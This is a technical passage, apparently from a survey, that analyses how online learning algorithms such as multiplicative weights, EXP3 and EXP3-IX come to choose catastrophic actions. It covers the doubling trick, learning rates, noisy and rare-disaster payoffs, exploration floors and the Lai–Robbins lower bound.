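The doubling trick is an older way to handle an unknown horizon. The learner plans for one round, then for two, four, eight and so on. Each time a planned horizon runs out, the learner discards everything it has learned and starts again with the learning rate suited to the next horizon. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Auer and colleagues.

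Each restart discards the accumulated payoffs and resets every weight, so the catastrophic action returns to its starting probability. If the starting weights are equal, the chance of catastrophe in the first round after a restart is 50%, however small it had become just before. The learner then repeats the dangerous early phase, which takes longer each time because each restart lowers the learning rate by a factor of √2.

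A block of n rounds adds about 0.29√n / Δ catastrophic choices. Each block is twice as long as the one before, so it adds about √2 times as many. The total over all blocks is therefore about 1 + 1/√2 + 1/2 + … ≈ 3.41 times the number in the latest block. Besson and Kaufmann find the same factor of 3.41 when they work out how much doubling worsens a regret bound of order √T. Multiplying the horizon by 2.62 each time, instead of 2, gives the lowest factor, which is still 3.33.

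At Δ = 0.1, a learner that has finished 14 blocks has played 16,383 rounds and made about 870 catastrophic choices. A single run tuned to that horizon would have made about 377, and one with the decreasing schedule about 60. The total grows without limit because each restart adds at least 0.5 to the expected number of catastrophic choices. Mourtada and Gaïffas confirm that restarts keep the regret at order √T even when the gap is 1. A small starting probability reduces every block's contribution, but the total still grows with √T.

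Most of this harm comes from discarding the payoff totals. If a learner lowered its rate at the same moments but kept those totals, then at round 8,192, with Δ = 0.1, the catastrophic action's log-odds would rise from −30.1 to −21.3, and its probability from about 10⁻¹³ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A full restart raises the probability to 1/2.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that doubles an estimate of its regret, rather than the horizon, and does so only when the observed losses exceed a threshold. It also mixes the learner's probabilities with those of a trusted baseline policy, staying close to the baseline at first. If the baseline never takes the catastrophic action, this reduces the risk in the early rounds, when the risk is greatest for an equally weighted learner. However, the algorithm's guarantee only limits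 the expected payoff shortfall against the baseline to order (log T)², which can still allow a single catastrophic choice.

### The case against a very high rate

With a steady gap and accurately reported payoffs, a higher learning rate η always reduces the risk. As η grows without limit, the expected number of catastrophic choices falls to p0, the probability of a catastrophic choice in the first round, before any feedback. There are two reasons not to set η that high.

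A higher learning rate can increase worst-case regret. In an example from de Rooij and colleagues, losses alternate between two actions so that the leading action always incurs the next loss. Multiplicative weights then has a regret per round of 1 / (1 + exp(−η/2)) − 1/2, which is about η/8 for small η and matches the second term of the regret bound. At η = 1, the learner loses 0.12 more per round than it would by sticking to either action, and at η = 10 it loses 0.49 more. This regret per round does not shrink as the run goes on.

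The learner can also choose the catastrophic action because it overreacts to noise. Suppose that in each round the safe action yields a payoff of 1 with probability 0.55 and the catastrophic action yields 1 with probability 0.45, independently, and each yields 0 otherwise. The mean gap is 0.1. The safe action's lead in total payoff is then a random walk that rises by one with probability 0.3025 and falls by one with probability 0.2025. On average, the walk is at each level from zero up for ten rounds, and at level −k for 10 × 0.669^k rounds, where 0.669 is 0.2025 / 0.3025. The exact expected number of catastrophic actions is the sum, over all levels, of the average number of rounds at that level times the learner's probability of choosing the catastrophic action there.

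With equal starting weights, raising the learning rate does not increase the expected number of catastrophic actions in this example, but it eventually stops reducing it. The expected number never falls below 25, because the catastrophic action sometimes has the better record by chance. A high rate can do much more harm when the learner starts with a low probability of catastrophe, such as the p0 = 10⁻⁶ used in the table.

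| Learning rate η | Expected number, steady gap of 0.1 | Expected number, noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.5 |
| no limit | 10⁻⁶ | 20 |

A starting probability of one in a million puts the log-odds at −13.8. To reach even odds by luck, the catastrophic action would need a lead of 69 payoffs at a learning rate of η = 0.2, but only three at η = 5. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 1 cuts the total risk to a fifth if the payoff gap is steady, but increases it more than a thousandfold if the payoffs are this noisy.

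## Payoff gaps that are small, noisy or rarely visible

Multiplicative weights responds to the payoffs the learner receives, whether or not they reflect the harm an action does. Suppose a factory's control system chooses between two settings, one of which pollutes a river. If the payoffs depend only on output, and the polluting setting produces slightly more, that setting's payoff gap is negative. With a gap of −0.02 and η = 0.1, its log-odds rise by 0.002 a round. Even if it starts with a probability of one in a million, it reaches 50% after about 6,900 rounds.

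Including the harm in the payoffs does not always solve the problem. A very large loss distorts the scale used to compare all the other payoffs, noise can hide a small payoff gap for a long time, and a rare disaster may not appear in the payoffs until the action that causes it already has more weight than the alternative. As before, figures without a named source are calculated from the update rule, for two actions with equal starting weights and full feedback unless stated otherwise.

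### Very large losses

Suppose ordinary payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −M, where M = 1,000. The standard regret bound assumes that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so to use it, a designer divides every payoff by about M. An action that causes a catastrophe in every round then has a gap of about 1, and at η = 0.1 the learner chooses it 7.2 times on average. But every other gap shrinks by a factor of M. If two safe actions have original payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6, the learner takes 230 rounds to give the better one 99% of the probability without rescaling, and 230,000 rounds with it.

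Dividing the payoffs by M has the same effect as dividing η by M, so this is the same slowdown that a regret-optimal rate causes when losses can be as large as M. *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (2009) makes the converse point that raising the learning rate amounts to scaling up both the payoffs and their noise.

Without rescaling, a single observation of the catastrophe multiplies the action's odds by exp(−ηM). At η = 0.1 this is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the action has a loss of M in every round, the learner observes that loss after the first round, even if it took the other action. The expected number of catastrophic choices is then the starting probability of 0.5.

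The regret bound, however, becomes useless, because its second term grows with the square of the payoff range. Here that term is 12,500 per round, although the learner cannot lose more than about 1,000 in a round. The learner can also do badly in practice. If two actions take turns losing 1,000, it almost always chooses the one about to lose when their total losses differ, and chooses at random when the totals are equal. It loses about 750 per round on average, while sticking to either action would lose 500.

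A single false alarm can also make a safe action less likely for a long time. Suppose a faulty sensor once reports a loss of 1,000 for a safe action whose true payoff is 0.1 higher per round than the alternative's. The action needs 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 rounds to regain its earlier odds, whatever the learning rate. Capping the recorded loss would shorten the recovery, but it would also understate real catastrophes.

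### Noisy payoffs

Random payoff errors that average out to zero slow the learner down, but they do not keep a bad action likely in the long run. Bravo and Mertikopoulos prove that the probability of a strictly dominated action tends to zero with probability 1, however strong the noise. In their continuous-time model, each action's score accumulates its true payoff plus Brownian noise, which is equivalent to adding an independent, normally distributed error every round. The learning rate can fall over time as long as η_t × t grows without limit, which rules out rates of the form λ/t.

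The true gap adds up in proportion to t, while the errors partly cancel, so their total grows only slightly faster than √t. Let σ be the standard deviation of each action's error per round. For multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate, the paper's long-run bound becomes

p_t ≤ exp(−η × [Δt − 2(1 + ε)σ√(t ln ln t)])

for any positive ε and all sufficiently late rounds. With Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and ε close to zero, the noise term is 44% as large as the accumulated gap at round 1,000, but under 2% as large at round one million.

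The long-run bound does not specify when "sufficiently late" begins. A second bound covers a particular round t. The chance that p_t is still above a level δ is at most the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

(Δt − ln(1/δ) / η) / (σ√(2t))

The numerator is how far the accumulated gap exceeds the amount needed to bring the odds down to δ. The denominator is the standard deviation of the accumulated error in the difference between the two actions' payoffs. The table uses η = 0.1, Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1%.

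| Round | Probability of the bad action without noise | Chance that it is above 0.1% with noise, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 691 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16% |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.002% |

For large t, the chance in the last column falls roughly as exp(−Δ²t / (4σ²)). Bravo and Mertikopoulos print 2σ² instead of 4σ² in this exponent, but their own bound implies 4σ². The learning rate does not appear in the exponent, but a higher rate lowers the threshold ln(1/δ) / η in the full formula.

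The average time until the probability first drops to δ satisfies the bound given earlier with the practice formula. With equal starting weights, that bound is ln(1/δ) / (ηΔ), or 691 rounds in the example. The learner would need the same time without noise, to within a fraction of a round.

Once the probability has dropped to δ, it can rise again. The log-odds follow a random walk with a downward drift, and a standard formula for Brownian motion, which Bravo and Mertikopoulos use in another proof, gives the chance of a relapse. The chance that the bad action's odds ever grow to F times their present value is

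F^(−Δ / (ησ²))

At η = 0.1, the exponent in the example is −4, so the chance that the odds ever grow tenfold is 1 in 10,000. At η = 1, the exponent is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

The same model gives a simple rule for choosing η when the starting probability p0 is small. Noise raises the average odds even though it leaves the average log-odds unchanged, because an upward swing in log-odds adds more to the odds than an equal downward swing removes. On average, the odds are multiplied each round by

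exp(−ηΔ + η²σ²)

Over all rounds, the expected number of catastrophic choices is at most about p0 / (ηΔ − η²σ²), if η is below Δ/σ². This bound is smallest at η = Δ / (2σ²), where it equals 4σ²p0 / Δ². For Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the best rate is 0.2 and the bound is 100 × p0. With p0 = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 10⁻⁴, which matches the exact calculation for noisy 0-or-1 payoffs at η = 0.2.

### When noise swamps the gap

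The noise results hold for any positive gap, but a small gap can take very many rounds to stand out from the noise. The accumulated gap equals one standard deviation of the accumulated error at t = 2σ² / Δ². With σ = 0.5, this takes 50 rounds for a gap of 0.1 and 5,000 rounds for a gap of 0.01. After those 5,000 rounds, the worse action still has the higher total payoff in 16% of runs. Changing the learning rate cannot affect which total is higher.

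*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves that under persistent noise, every player using multiplicative weights or a related rule comes arbitrarily close to choosing a single action with certainty. This happens in finite time and in any game. The player may later leave that action, but keeps returning to near-certainty on some action.

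When two actions have equal average payoffs, their log-odds follow a random walk without drift. At η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the learner takes about 4,200 rounds on average to put 99% of the probability on one action, and it is equally likely to be either. If one of the actions does harm that the payoffs leave out, noise alone will sometimes make the learner choose it almost every time. These episodes eventually stop if the harmful action's average payoff is even slightly lower.

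Bravo and Mertikopoulos assume that errors are independent across actions, but they show that dominated actions also die out when errors are correlated, though their numerical bounds then need adjusting. If the two actions' errors tend to rise and fall together, much of the noise cancels in the difference between their payoffs, and the learner finds the gap sooner. The noise may also depend on the learner's current probabilities. *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* gives the example of a player whose readings are accurate for the action it is using but unreliable for actions it rarely uses. Dominated actions die out in that case too.

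If an error favours the bad action by more than Δ on average, the observed gap changes sign and the learner moves towards the bad action. The models also exclude sudden jumps, such as a rare disaster. Bravo and Mertikopoulos name stock price crashes and momentary link failures in data networks as shocks that their continuous noise does not cover.

### Disasters that are rare

Suppose a safe action always pays 0. A risky action pays 0.01 in most rounds, but in each round there is a chance of 10⁻⁴ that it costs 1,000. Its average payoff is

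0.01 − 10⁻⁴ × 1,000 = −0.09

so it is worse by 0.09 a round. The learner uses η = 0.1 and sees the payoffs of both actions. Here the choice itself does no harm in most rounds, so the risk to count is the chance of suffering a disaster, meaning that the learner chooses the risky action in a round when disaster strikes.

Until the first disaster, the learner sees only the extra 0.01. The risky action's log-odds therefore rise by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a round, and after n quiet rounds its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.001n)). The first disaster comes after exactly n quiet rounds with probability 10⁻⁴ × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and adding over all n gives the chance that the learner is choosing the risky action when the first disaster strikes. Replacing the sum with an integral, and writing u for 0.001n, gives

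∫ 0.1 × exp(−0.1u) / (1 + exp(−u)) du, from u = 0 to infinity

Expanding 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) as 1 − exp(−u) + exp(−2u) − … and integrating term by term turns this into

1 − 0.1/1.1 + 0.1/2.1 − 0.1/3.1 + … ≈ 0.938

So the learner suffers the first disaster about 94% of the time. The first disaster comes after 10,000 rounds on average. By then, the log-odds would be about +10 and the probability of the risky action would be 99.995%.

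The disaster then lowers the risky action's log-odds by 100, and the learner switches to the safe action almost at once. The risky action would return to even odds only after an exceptionally long quiet period, and the chance of this ever happening is about 1 in 2,000. The learner therefore chooses the safe action in the long run, but in most runs only after the disaster has occurred.

The harm comes from how the loss is spread over time. If the designer knew the odds and subtracted the average disaster loss of 0.1 from the risky action's payoff every round, the learner would face a steady gap of 0.09 and choose the risky action about 77 times in total. With a disaster probability of 10⁻⁴ per choice, its chance of ever suffering a disaster would be under 1%. With the actual payoffs, it chooses the risky action about 9,400 times on average before the first disaster is over.

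Rare disasters are more misleading than normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance. After 10,000 rounds, the risky action has the higher total payoff in 37% of runs, which are the runs that have not yet had a disaster. With normally distributed noise, it would have the higher total in 18% of runs.

If the starting weights are equal, the chance of suffering the first disaster is at least 50% at any learning rate η, because the log-odds of choosing the risky action can only rise before then. Let g be the risky action's everyday advantage, q the chance of disaster per round, and a = q / (ηg). The chance of suffering the first disaster is about 1 − a ln 2 when a is small, 69% when a = 1, and close to 50% when a is large. In the example, a is 0.1.

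A small starting probability helps much less than it did with a steady gap. If the risky action starts at one in a million, its probability takes about 13,800 rounds without a disaster to reach one half, and a quarter of runs go that long without one. The learner still has about a 26% chance of suffering the first disaster.

Practice rounds, in which a disaster does no real harm, protect the learner only if a disaster occurs during them. Otherwise, they make the learner more likely to choose the risky action when the real run begins. After 10,000 practice rounds, there is a 37% chance that the learner has not yet seen a disaster. Reducing that chance to 0.1% takes about 69,000 rounds.

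### The same disaster with rescaled payoffs

Dividing all payoffs by 1,000 puts them on the scale that the regret bound assumes. With η unchanged, the log-odds of the risky action now rise by one millionth in a quiet round and fall by 0.1 at a disaster. The learner therefore barely moves towards the risky action before the first disaster and barely moves away from it afterwards.

| | Payoffs as given | Payoffs divided by 1,000 |
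|---|---|---|
| Probability of the risky action after 10,000 quiet rounds | 99.995% | 50.25% |
| Chance of suffering the first disaster | 93.8% | 50.25% |
| Chance of suffering any disaster within 10,000 rounds | 57% | 39% |
| Average number of disasters suffered in an endless run | 0.94 | 8.0 |
| Chance of suffering at least one in an endless run | 94% | 99.99% |

Rescaling therefore reduces the risk in a short run and increases it in a long one. If the disaster is irreversible and the run never stops, the probability that it eventually happens is at least 94%, with or without rescaling.

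The rescaled learner is even slower at the regret-optimal learning rate, which is 0.00235 for a million rounds. By the end of the run, the risky action's probability has fallen only from 50% to about 45%. About 100 disasters occur in the run, and the learner incurs 47 of them on average. Its average regret is about 43 in rescaled units, compared with a worst-case bound of 589.

### Other learners' attitudes to risk

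Some learning rules avoid variable payoffs without being designed to. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove this for ε-Greedy, a learner with bandit feedback. In round t, it picks an action at random with probability ε_t and otherwise chooses the action with the highest average payoff so far. They assume that ε_t tends to zero but sums to infinity over all rounds.

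The paper's main theorem covers actions with equal average payoffs. If one action always gives the same payoff and the others have symmetric, continuous payoff distributions, the probability of choosing the constant one tends to 1. The paper calls this perfect risk aversion.

The learner comes to favor the safe action because it collects less data on an action after a bad result. When the risky action's average is above the safe one's, the learner chooses it almost every round, and the new data soon corrects an average that was high by luck. When the risky action's average is below, the learner tries it only on the rare exploratory rounds, so an average that is low by bad luck can last for a very long time. The proof treats the risky action's total payoff as a random walk that moves quickly when it is above zero and slowly when it is below, and therefore spends nearly all its time below zero.

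The same bias can keep a learner from favoring a better action. In one simulation in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), the safe action had a payoff of 0 and the risky one had a random payoff with a mean of 0.1. After 1,000 steps, ε-Greedy still chose the safe action more than half the time.

Haupt and Narayanan prove that two changes to the learner each restore risk neutrality, meaning that actions with equal mean payoffs have equal long-run probabilities. One adds a bonus for actions with little data, and works for any number of actions if the bonus is large enough. The other divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that action. The proof for this second change requires enough exploration and covers only two actions with mean payoffs of zero, one of which always has a payoff of zero. Dividing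 by the probability itself makes the payoff estimates unbiased, but in their simulation it made the learner prefer the riskier action.

This mechanism does not carry over to multiplicative weights with full feedback, because the learner sees every action's payoff whatever it chooses, so a bad result does not reduce the data it gets. If two actions have equal means, the difference between their total payoffs is a random walk without drift, and in the long run each action is equally likely to be ahead. The learner is risk-neutral by Haupt and Narayanan's definition.

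Over a shorter run, the learner can still favour the action with the rare disaster. Raising the everyday advantage in the example from 0.01 to 0.1 gives both actions a mean payoff of 0. After 1,000 rounds, 90% of runs have had no disaster, and in those the learner chooses the risky action with probability 99.995%.

The linear form of the rule, which multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, penalizes an action with variable losses more than one with steady losses of the same mean. At η = 0.5, an action that always loses 0.5 has its log-weight lowered by 0.288 a round, while an action that loses 0 or 1 with equal chance has its log-weight lowered by 0.347 on average. After 100 rounds, the variable action's log-odds relative to the steady action are about −5.9 on average. Bravo and Mertikopoulos discuss a biological model with a similar effect, in which random shocks directly affect the growth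 of each type in a population. The types compete as if each one's payoff were lower by half the variance of its shocks.

The kind of risk aversion ε-Greedy shows would not prevent the rare disaster either. Until the first disaster, the risky action's average payoff is 0.01 above the safe action's, so ε-Greedy chooses it in every non-exploratory round. With bandit feedback, the learner observes only the payoffs of actions it takes, so it can't observe a disaster without incurring one. ε-Greedy starts avoiding the risky action only after a disaster pulls that action's average payoff below zero, and the first disaster will do so unless the learner had already taken the action about 100,000 times.

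## Learning only from one's own choices, and exploration floors

Multiplicative weights needs a payoff for every action in every round, but under bandit feedback the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. EXP3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") estimates the others. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) presents it as a variant of Hedge for a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he played. As before, figures without a named source are calculated from the update rule.

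### EXP3 step by step

All weights start at 1. The designer picks a number γ between 0 and 1, and each round has four steps:

1. The learner sets p_i = (1 − γ) × w_i / (w_1 + … + w_K) + γ/K.
2. It draws an action from these probabilities and sees that action's payoff.
3. It estimates the payoff of the chosen action as payoff / p_i, and the payoff of every other action as 0.
4. It multiplies each weight by exp(η × estimated payoff), with η = γ/K.

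Dividing by p_i makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not choose the action. If an action has a payoff of 0.8 and a probability of 25%, its estimate is 3.2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.8. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over the learner's random choice equals the true payoff.

The term γ/K in step 1 is an exploration floor. Auer and colleagues explain that without it the learner might stop choosing a good action whose early payoffs happened to be low, and so never see its later, higher payoffs. The floor also limits the size of the estimates. No probability is below γ/K, so no estimate exceeds K/γ, and no weight grows by more than a factor of e in one round.

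### While the catastrophic action is untried

Whether the learner works with payoffs or losses matters under bandit feedback but not under full feedback. This is because a learner with bandit feedback records a 0 for every action it did not take, and 0 is the best possible loss but the worst possible payoff.

Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, describe the version with losses and no floor. The chosen action's weight is multiplied by exp(−η × loss / p_i), and all other weights stay the same. The chosen action holds a share p_i of the total weight W, so for small η it loses about

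p_i × W × η × loss / p_i = η × loss × W

The probability p_i cancels, so the total weight shrinks by a fraction η × loss whichever action the learner took. An untried catastrophic action keeps its weight while the total shrinks. Its probability after t rounds is therefore about

p0 × exp(η × loss × t)

where the loss is that of the safe actions the learner has been taking. Sato and Ito prove that the total weight never falls by more than a factor of 1 − η in one round, which limits how fast this probability can rise.

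With payoffs and no exploration floor, the same steps give the opposite result. The total weight grows by a fraction η × payoff each round, so the untried action's probability falls as p0 × exp(−η × payoff × t).

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.8, the catastrophic action would give 0.4 and starts with a probability of one in a million, and learning runs for 10,000 rounds. Sato and Ito's learning rate is √(2 ln K / (KT)), where K is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. With two actions, this is 0.0083, which the table uses throughout.

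| Learner | Probability of the catastrophic action after 5,000 rounds, if still untried | Chance of taking it at least once in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.03% |
| EXP3 with payoffs, no floor | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.015% |
| EXP3 with losses, no floor | 0.4% | all but certain |

With losses, half of runs include a catastrophic choice by about round 4,200, and 99% do by round 5,400. The small starting probability protects a learner with full feedback, but here it only delays the first catastrophic choice.

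The outcome depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. If the designer subtracts 0.8 from every payoff, the safe action's payoff becomes 0, so no weight changes until the learner tries the catastrophic action, and the probability of that action stays at one in a million. The total risk over 10,000 rounds is then 1%.

The version with payoffs looks safest even though it has learned nothing about the catastrophic action. It would lower the probability of an untried action at the same rate even if that action were the best one. Auer and colleagues' exploration floor prevents this failure.

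### Why an unbiased estimate does not help

Suppose the catastrophic action has a loss of 1 and the learner takes it with a probability of one in a million. Its estimated loss is one million if the learner takes it and 0 otherwise. The estimate averages 1, which is the true loss, but only the cases in which the learner takes the action contribute to that average. A learner that has not yet taken the action has estimated its loss as 0 in every round.

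If the action is irreversible, learning ends at the first trial, so the large estimate comes too late to affect later choices. The survival probability is then the product of 1 − p_t over the rounds, with each p_t taken from the run in which the action is still untried. This product does not depend on the catastrophic action's own payoff, so a loss of 1 and a loss of 0.3 give the same survival probability, whereas under full feedback a larger gap makes the learner safer.

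Any protection has to come from something other than the action's own payoffs, such as a low starting weight combined with a suitable zero point, or a mentor the learner can ask instead of trying the action.

### What a constant floor costs

With a floor, the probability of the catastrophic action is at least γ/K in every round, whatever has happened so far. So

survival probability ≤ (1 − γ/K)^T

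and the floor alone contributes γT/K to the expected number of catastrophic choices. This holds however large the payoff gap is and however long the learner has practised.

Auer and colleagues choose γ to minimise their regret bound. If the designer knows only that no payoff exceeds 1, their formula is

γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T))

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. For 10 actions and a million rounds, K ln K is 23.03 and (e − 1)T is 1,718,282, so γ is 0.00366. Each action then has a floor of 0.000366, and a million rounds at that probability give about 366 catastrophic choices.

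| Rounds (10 actions) | γ | Expected catastrophic choices from the floor alone | Survival probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 3.7 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0366 | 37 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00366 | 366 | 10⁻¹⁵⁹ |

The floor falls as the horizon grows, but only like 1/√T, so the number of catastrophic choices rises like √T.

Choosing a much smaller γ does not rescue the algorithm's guarantee. The regret bound for any γ is

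regret ≤ (e − 1)γG + K ln K / γ

where G is the best single action's total payoff. Regret can never exceed T, so the bound tells the designer something only if K ln K / γ is below T. Rearranging gives γT/K > ln K. The left side is the expected number of catastrophic choices from the floor, and the survival probability is at most exp(−γT/K), which is then below 1/K. With 10 actions, every γ for which this bound is informative therefore leaves a survival probability under 10%. Keeping the floor's contribution down to 0.01 over a million rounds would need γ = 10⁻⁷, and the regret bound would then be 230 times the horizon.

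### Floors that shrink

The designer can also let the floor shrink over time, so that in round t each of the K actions has a probability of at least t^(−α) / K. The sum of t^(−α) over all rounds is finite only if α exceeds 1. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, a learner with α at or below 1 takes the catastrophic action infinitely often in an endless run, even though the floor tends to zero. The table shows the floor's contribution alone with 10 actions.

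| α | Expected number in a million rounds | Survival over a million rounds, at most | Expected number in an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | infinite |
| 1 | 1.44 | 24% | infinite |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 77% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 84% | 0.16 |

A floor with a finite total forces only finitely many trials of each safe action, so a good one that happens to give poor results early on may never be tried again.

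*Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Heliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos, 2017) analyses both kinds of floor when several players learn at once. In a potential game, when one player alone changes action, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Drivers choosing routes through a road network are a common example. The players use exponential weights with the same payoff / p_i estimates as EXP3, and their learning rates decrease over time.

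With a constant floor, the players' probabilities converge with probability 1 to an approximate Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. The smaller the floor, the closer the result is to an exact equilibrium. But each player keeps choosing every action with at least the floor probability forever.

With a floor that shrinks to zero slowly enough, the players converge to an exact Nash equilibrium. Let η_t be the learning rate and γ_t the total probability that the floor spreads over the actions in round t. The theorem allows learning rates proportional to t^(−β), with 1/2 < β ≤ 1, and requires η_t / γ_t² to tend to zero. Since η_t falls no faster than 1/t, γ_t must fall more slowly than 1/√t, so its sum over T rounds grows faster than √T. If the equilibrium doesn't use a player's catastrophic action, the probability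 of that action tends to zero, but the player still takes it infinitely often.

The floor has to shrink slowly because the variance of an action's payoff estimate grows like 1/p_i as its probability p_i falls. If the probabilities fell too fast, noise in the estimates could overwhelm the learning. Heliou and colleagues conjecture that their conditions are stricter than necessary. They also prove that play converges to an exact equilibrium with no floor when the players can estimate the payoffs of actions they did not take.

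### Floors that nobody sets

Some learning rules have a floor even though no line of the algorithm imposes a minimum probability.

Fixed-share mixing helps a learner keep up when the best action changes. After each update, the learner takes a small fraction of the total weight and divides it equally among all the actions. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) uses it to compete with the best sequence of actions that switches at most S times, and sets the fraction to S / (T − 1) for a run of T rounds. Each of the K actions then has a probability of at least S / (K(T − 1)) from the second round on. These minimum probabilities add up to S/K over the run, which is only 0.1 for one switch and 10 actions.

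The actual risk can be much larger, because the weight added in one round partly remains in later rounds. With full feedback, the catastrophic action's log-odds fall by c = ηΔ a round, so each addition lasts roughly 1/c rounds. The expected number of catastrophic actions from mixing is then about S / (Kc), or 10 when c = 0.01. Mixing also undoes a very low starting weight, since one round lifts the action to the floor.

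An entropy bonus has a similar effect. Entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how evenly a learner spreads its probability, and some learners maximise

expected payoff + τ × entropy

for a fixed positive τ. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so payoff_i − τ ln p_i must be the same for all actions. For the safe and the catastrophic action this gives

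log-odds = −Δ/τ

The log-odds stay at this value however long the learner continues, because the entropy term is weighed against the payoff of a single round. Plain multiplicative weights also has an entropy term, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe, but there it is weighed against the accumulated payoffs, and the gap between those grows every round.

Geometric discounting of old payoffs leads to the same formula. Suppose the learner multiplies all its payoff totals by λ, a number slightly below 1, before it adds each new payoff. The gap between the totals then approaches

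Δ × (1 + λ + λ² + …) = Δ / (1 − λ)

and the log-odds settle at −ηΔ / (1 − λ). This equals the result of an entropy bonus with τ = (1 − λ) / η. With η = 0.1, Δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.999, the log-odds settle at −10. The catastrophic action keeps a probability of 0.0045% in every round, which adds up to about 45 choices in a million rounds. If the learner forgets faster, at λ = 0.99, the log-odds settle at −1 and the probability at 27%.

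*Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) proves a continuous-time version of this link. If players discount their past payoffs exponentially and choose by a smooth rule such as exponential weights, their choice probabilities follow the replicator equation plus a penalty term that keeps those probabilities away from zero.

The floors from entropy bonuses and discounting depend on the payoff gap, unlike the floor in EXP3. Halving τ in the example, from 0.01 to 0.005, changes the log-odds from −10 to −20 and cuts the expected number of catastrophic actions over a million rounds from 45 to 0.002. But if the gap is 0.02 instead of 0.1, a τ of 0.01 leaves the catastrophic action with a probability of 12%.

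### EXP3-IX

An explicit floor hurts the learner even when no action is catastrophic. Neu points out that if many actions have high losses, the floor makes regret grow at a steady rate long after the learner has found the good actions. Researchers had widely believed that guarantees that hold with high probability required such a floor, and that the learner had to draw from the uniform distribution on the order of √(KT) times.

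EXP3-IX, where IX stands for "implicit exploration", shows that such guarantees do not need a floor. It works with losses and changes only the estimate:

estimated loss = loss / (p_i + κ)

where κ is a small positive number. The learner then draws actions in proportion to weight, with nothing added. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes the approach as "merely pretending to explore". An explicit floor keeps the estimates from fluctuating too much by changing the probabilities, while EXP3-IX does so by making the estimates slightly too low. Neu recommends κ = η/2 and proves a high-probability regret bound whose leading constant is 2.83, compared with 5.15 for the best earlier one.

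Removing the floor does not make the catastrophic action rare. The estimated loss of an untried action is still 0, so its probability still rises nearly as fast as before. After a catastrophe that the run survives, EXP3-IX also lowers the action's probability less than EXP3 without a floor does. In EXP3 without a floor, taking an action with a loss of 0.6 and a probability of one in a million lowers its log-odds by 0.6η / 10⁻⁶, which is 500 at η = 0.00083. In EXP3-IX the drop is at most 0.6η/κ = 1.2, so the action keeps at least 30% of its previous odds.

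One can estimate where the probability settles. Let ℓ_s and ℓ_c be the losses of the safe and the catastrophic action, and suppose that p_c, the probability of the catastrophic one, is already small. The safe action's losses raise the catastrophic action's log-odds by about ηℓ_s a round. The catastrophic action's own losses lower them by ηℓ_c / (p_c + κ) with probability p_c. The two effects balance on average when

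p_c = κ × ℓ_s / (ℓ_c − ℓ_s) = κℓ_s / Δ

For two actions, a million rounds and losses of 0.2 and 0.6, η is 0.00083 and κ is half of that, so p_c stays around 0.0002. The learner makes at least about 200 catastrophic choices. Since κ is proportional to 1/√T, this count grows like √T. This rough calculation fits what Neu observed in several experiments, where the algorithms "still draw every arm roughly √T times" although nothing forces them to. Neu leaves open whether every learner with near-optimal guarantees must draw every arm this often.

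These repeated trials help when payoffs change. Neu's main experiment has 10 actions and a million rounds. One action has the highest average loss, 0.6, in the first half and the lowest, 0.1, in the second. EXP3-IX handled the change much more reliably than plain EXP3 across a wide range of learning rates, and had clearly lower regret than EXP3.P, a version with an explicit floor. A learner that had permanently dropped this action by the halfway point would not have discovered that it improved.

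### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

One might hope that a better algorithm could stop trying bad actions when the payoffs never change. A theorem that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 limits this hope. It covers payoffs drawn independently from a fixed distribution for each action, and learners that are "uniformly good", meaning that on every problem in a given class their expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Such a learner must take each worse action, in expectation, at least about

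ln T / D

times in a long run. D measures how hard it is to mistake the action for the best one. Formally, it is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between the action's payoff distribution and any distribution in the class with a higher mean than the best action's.

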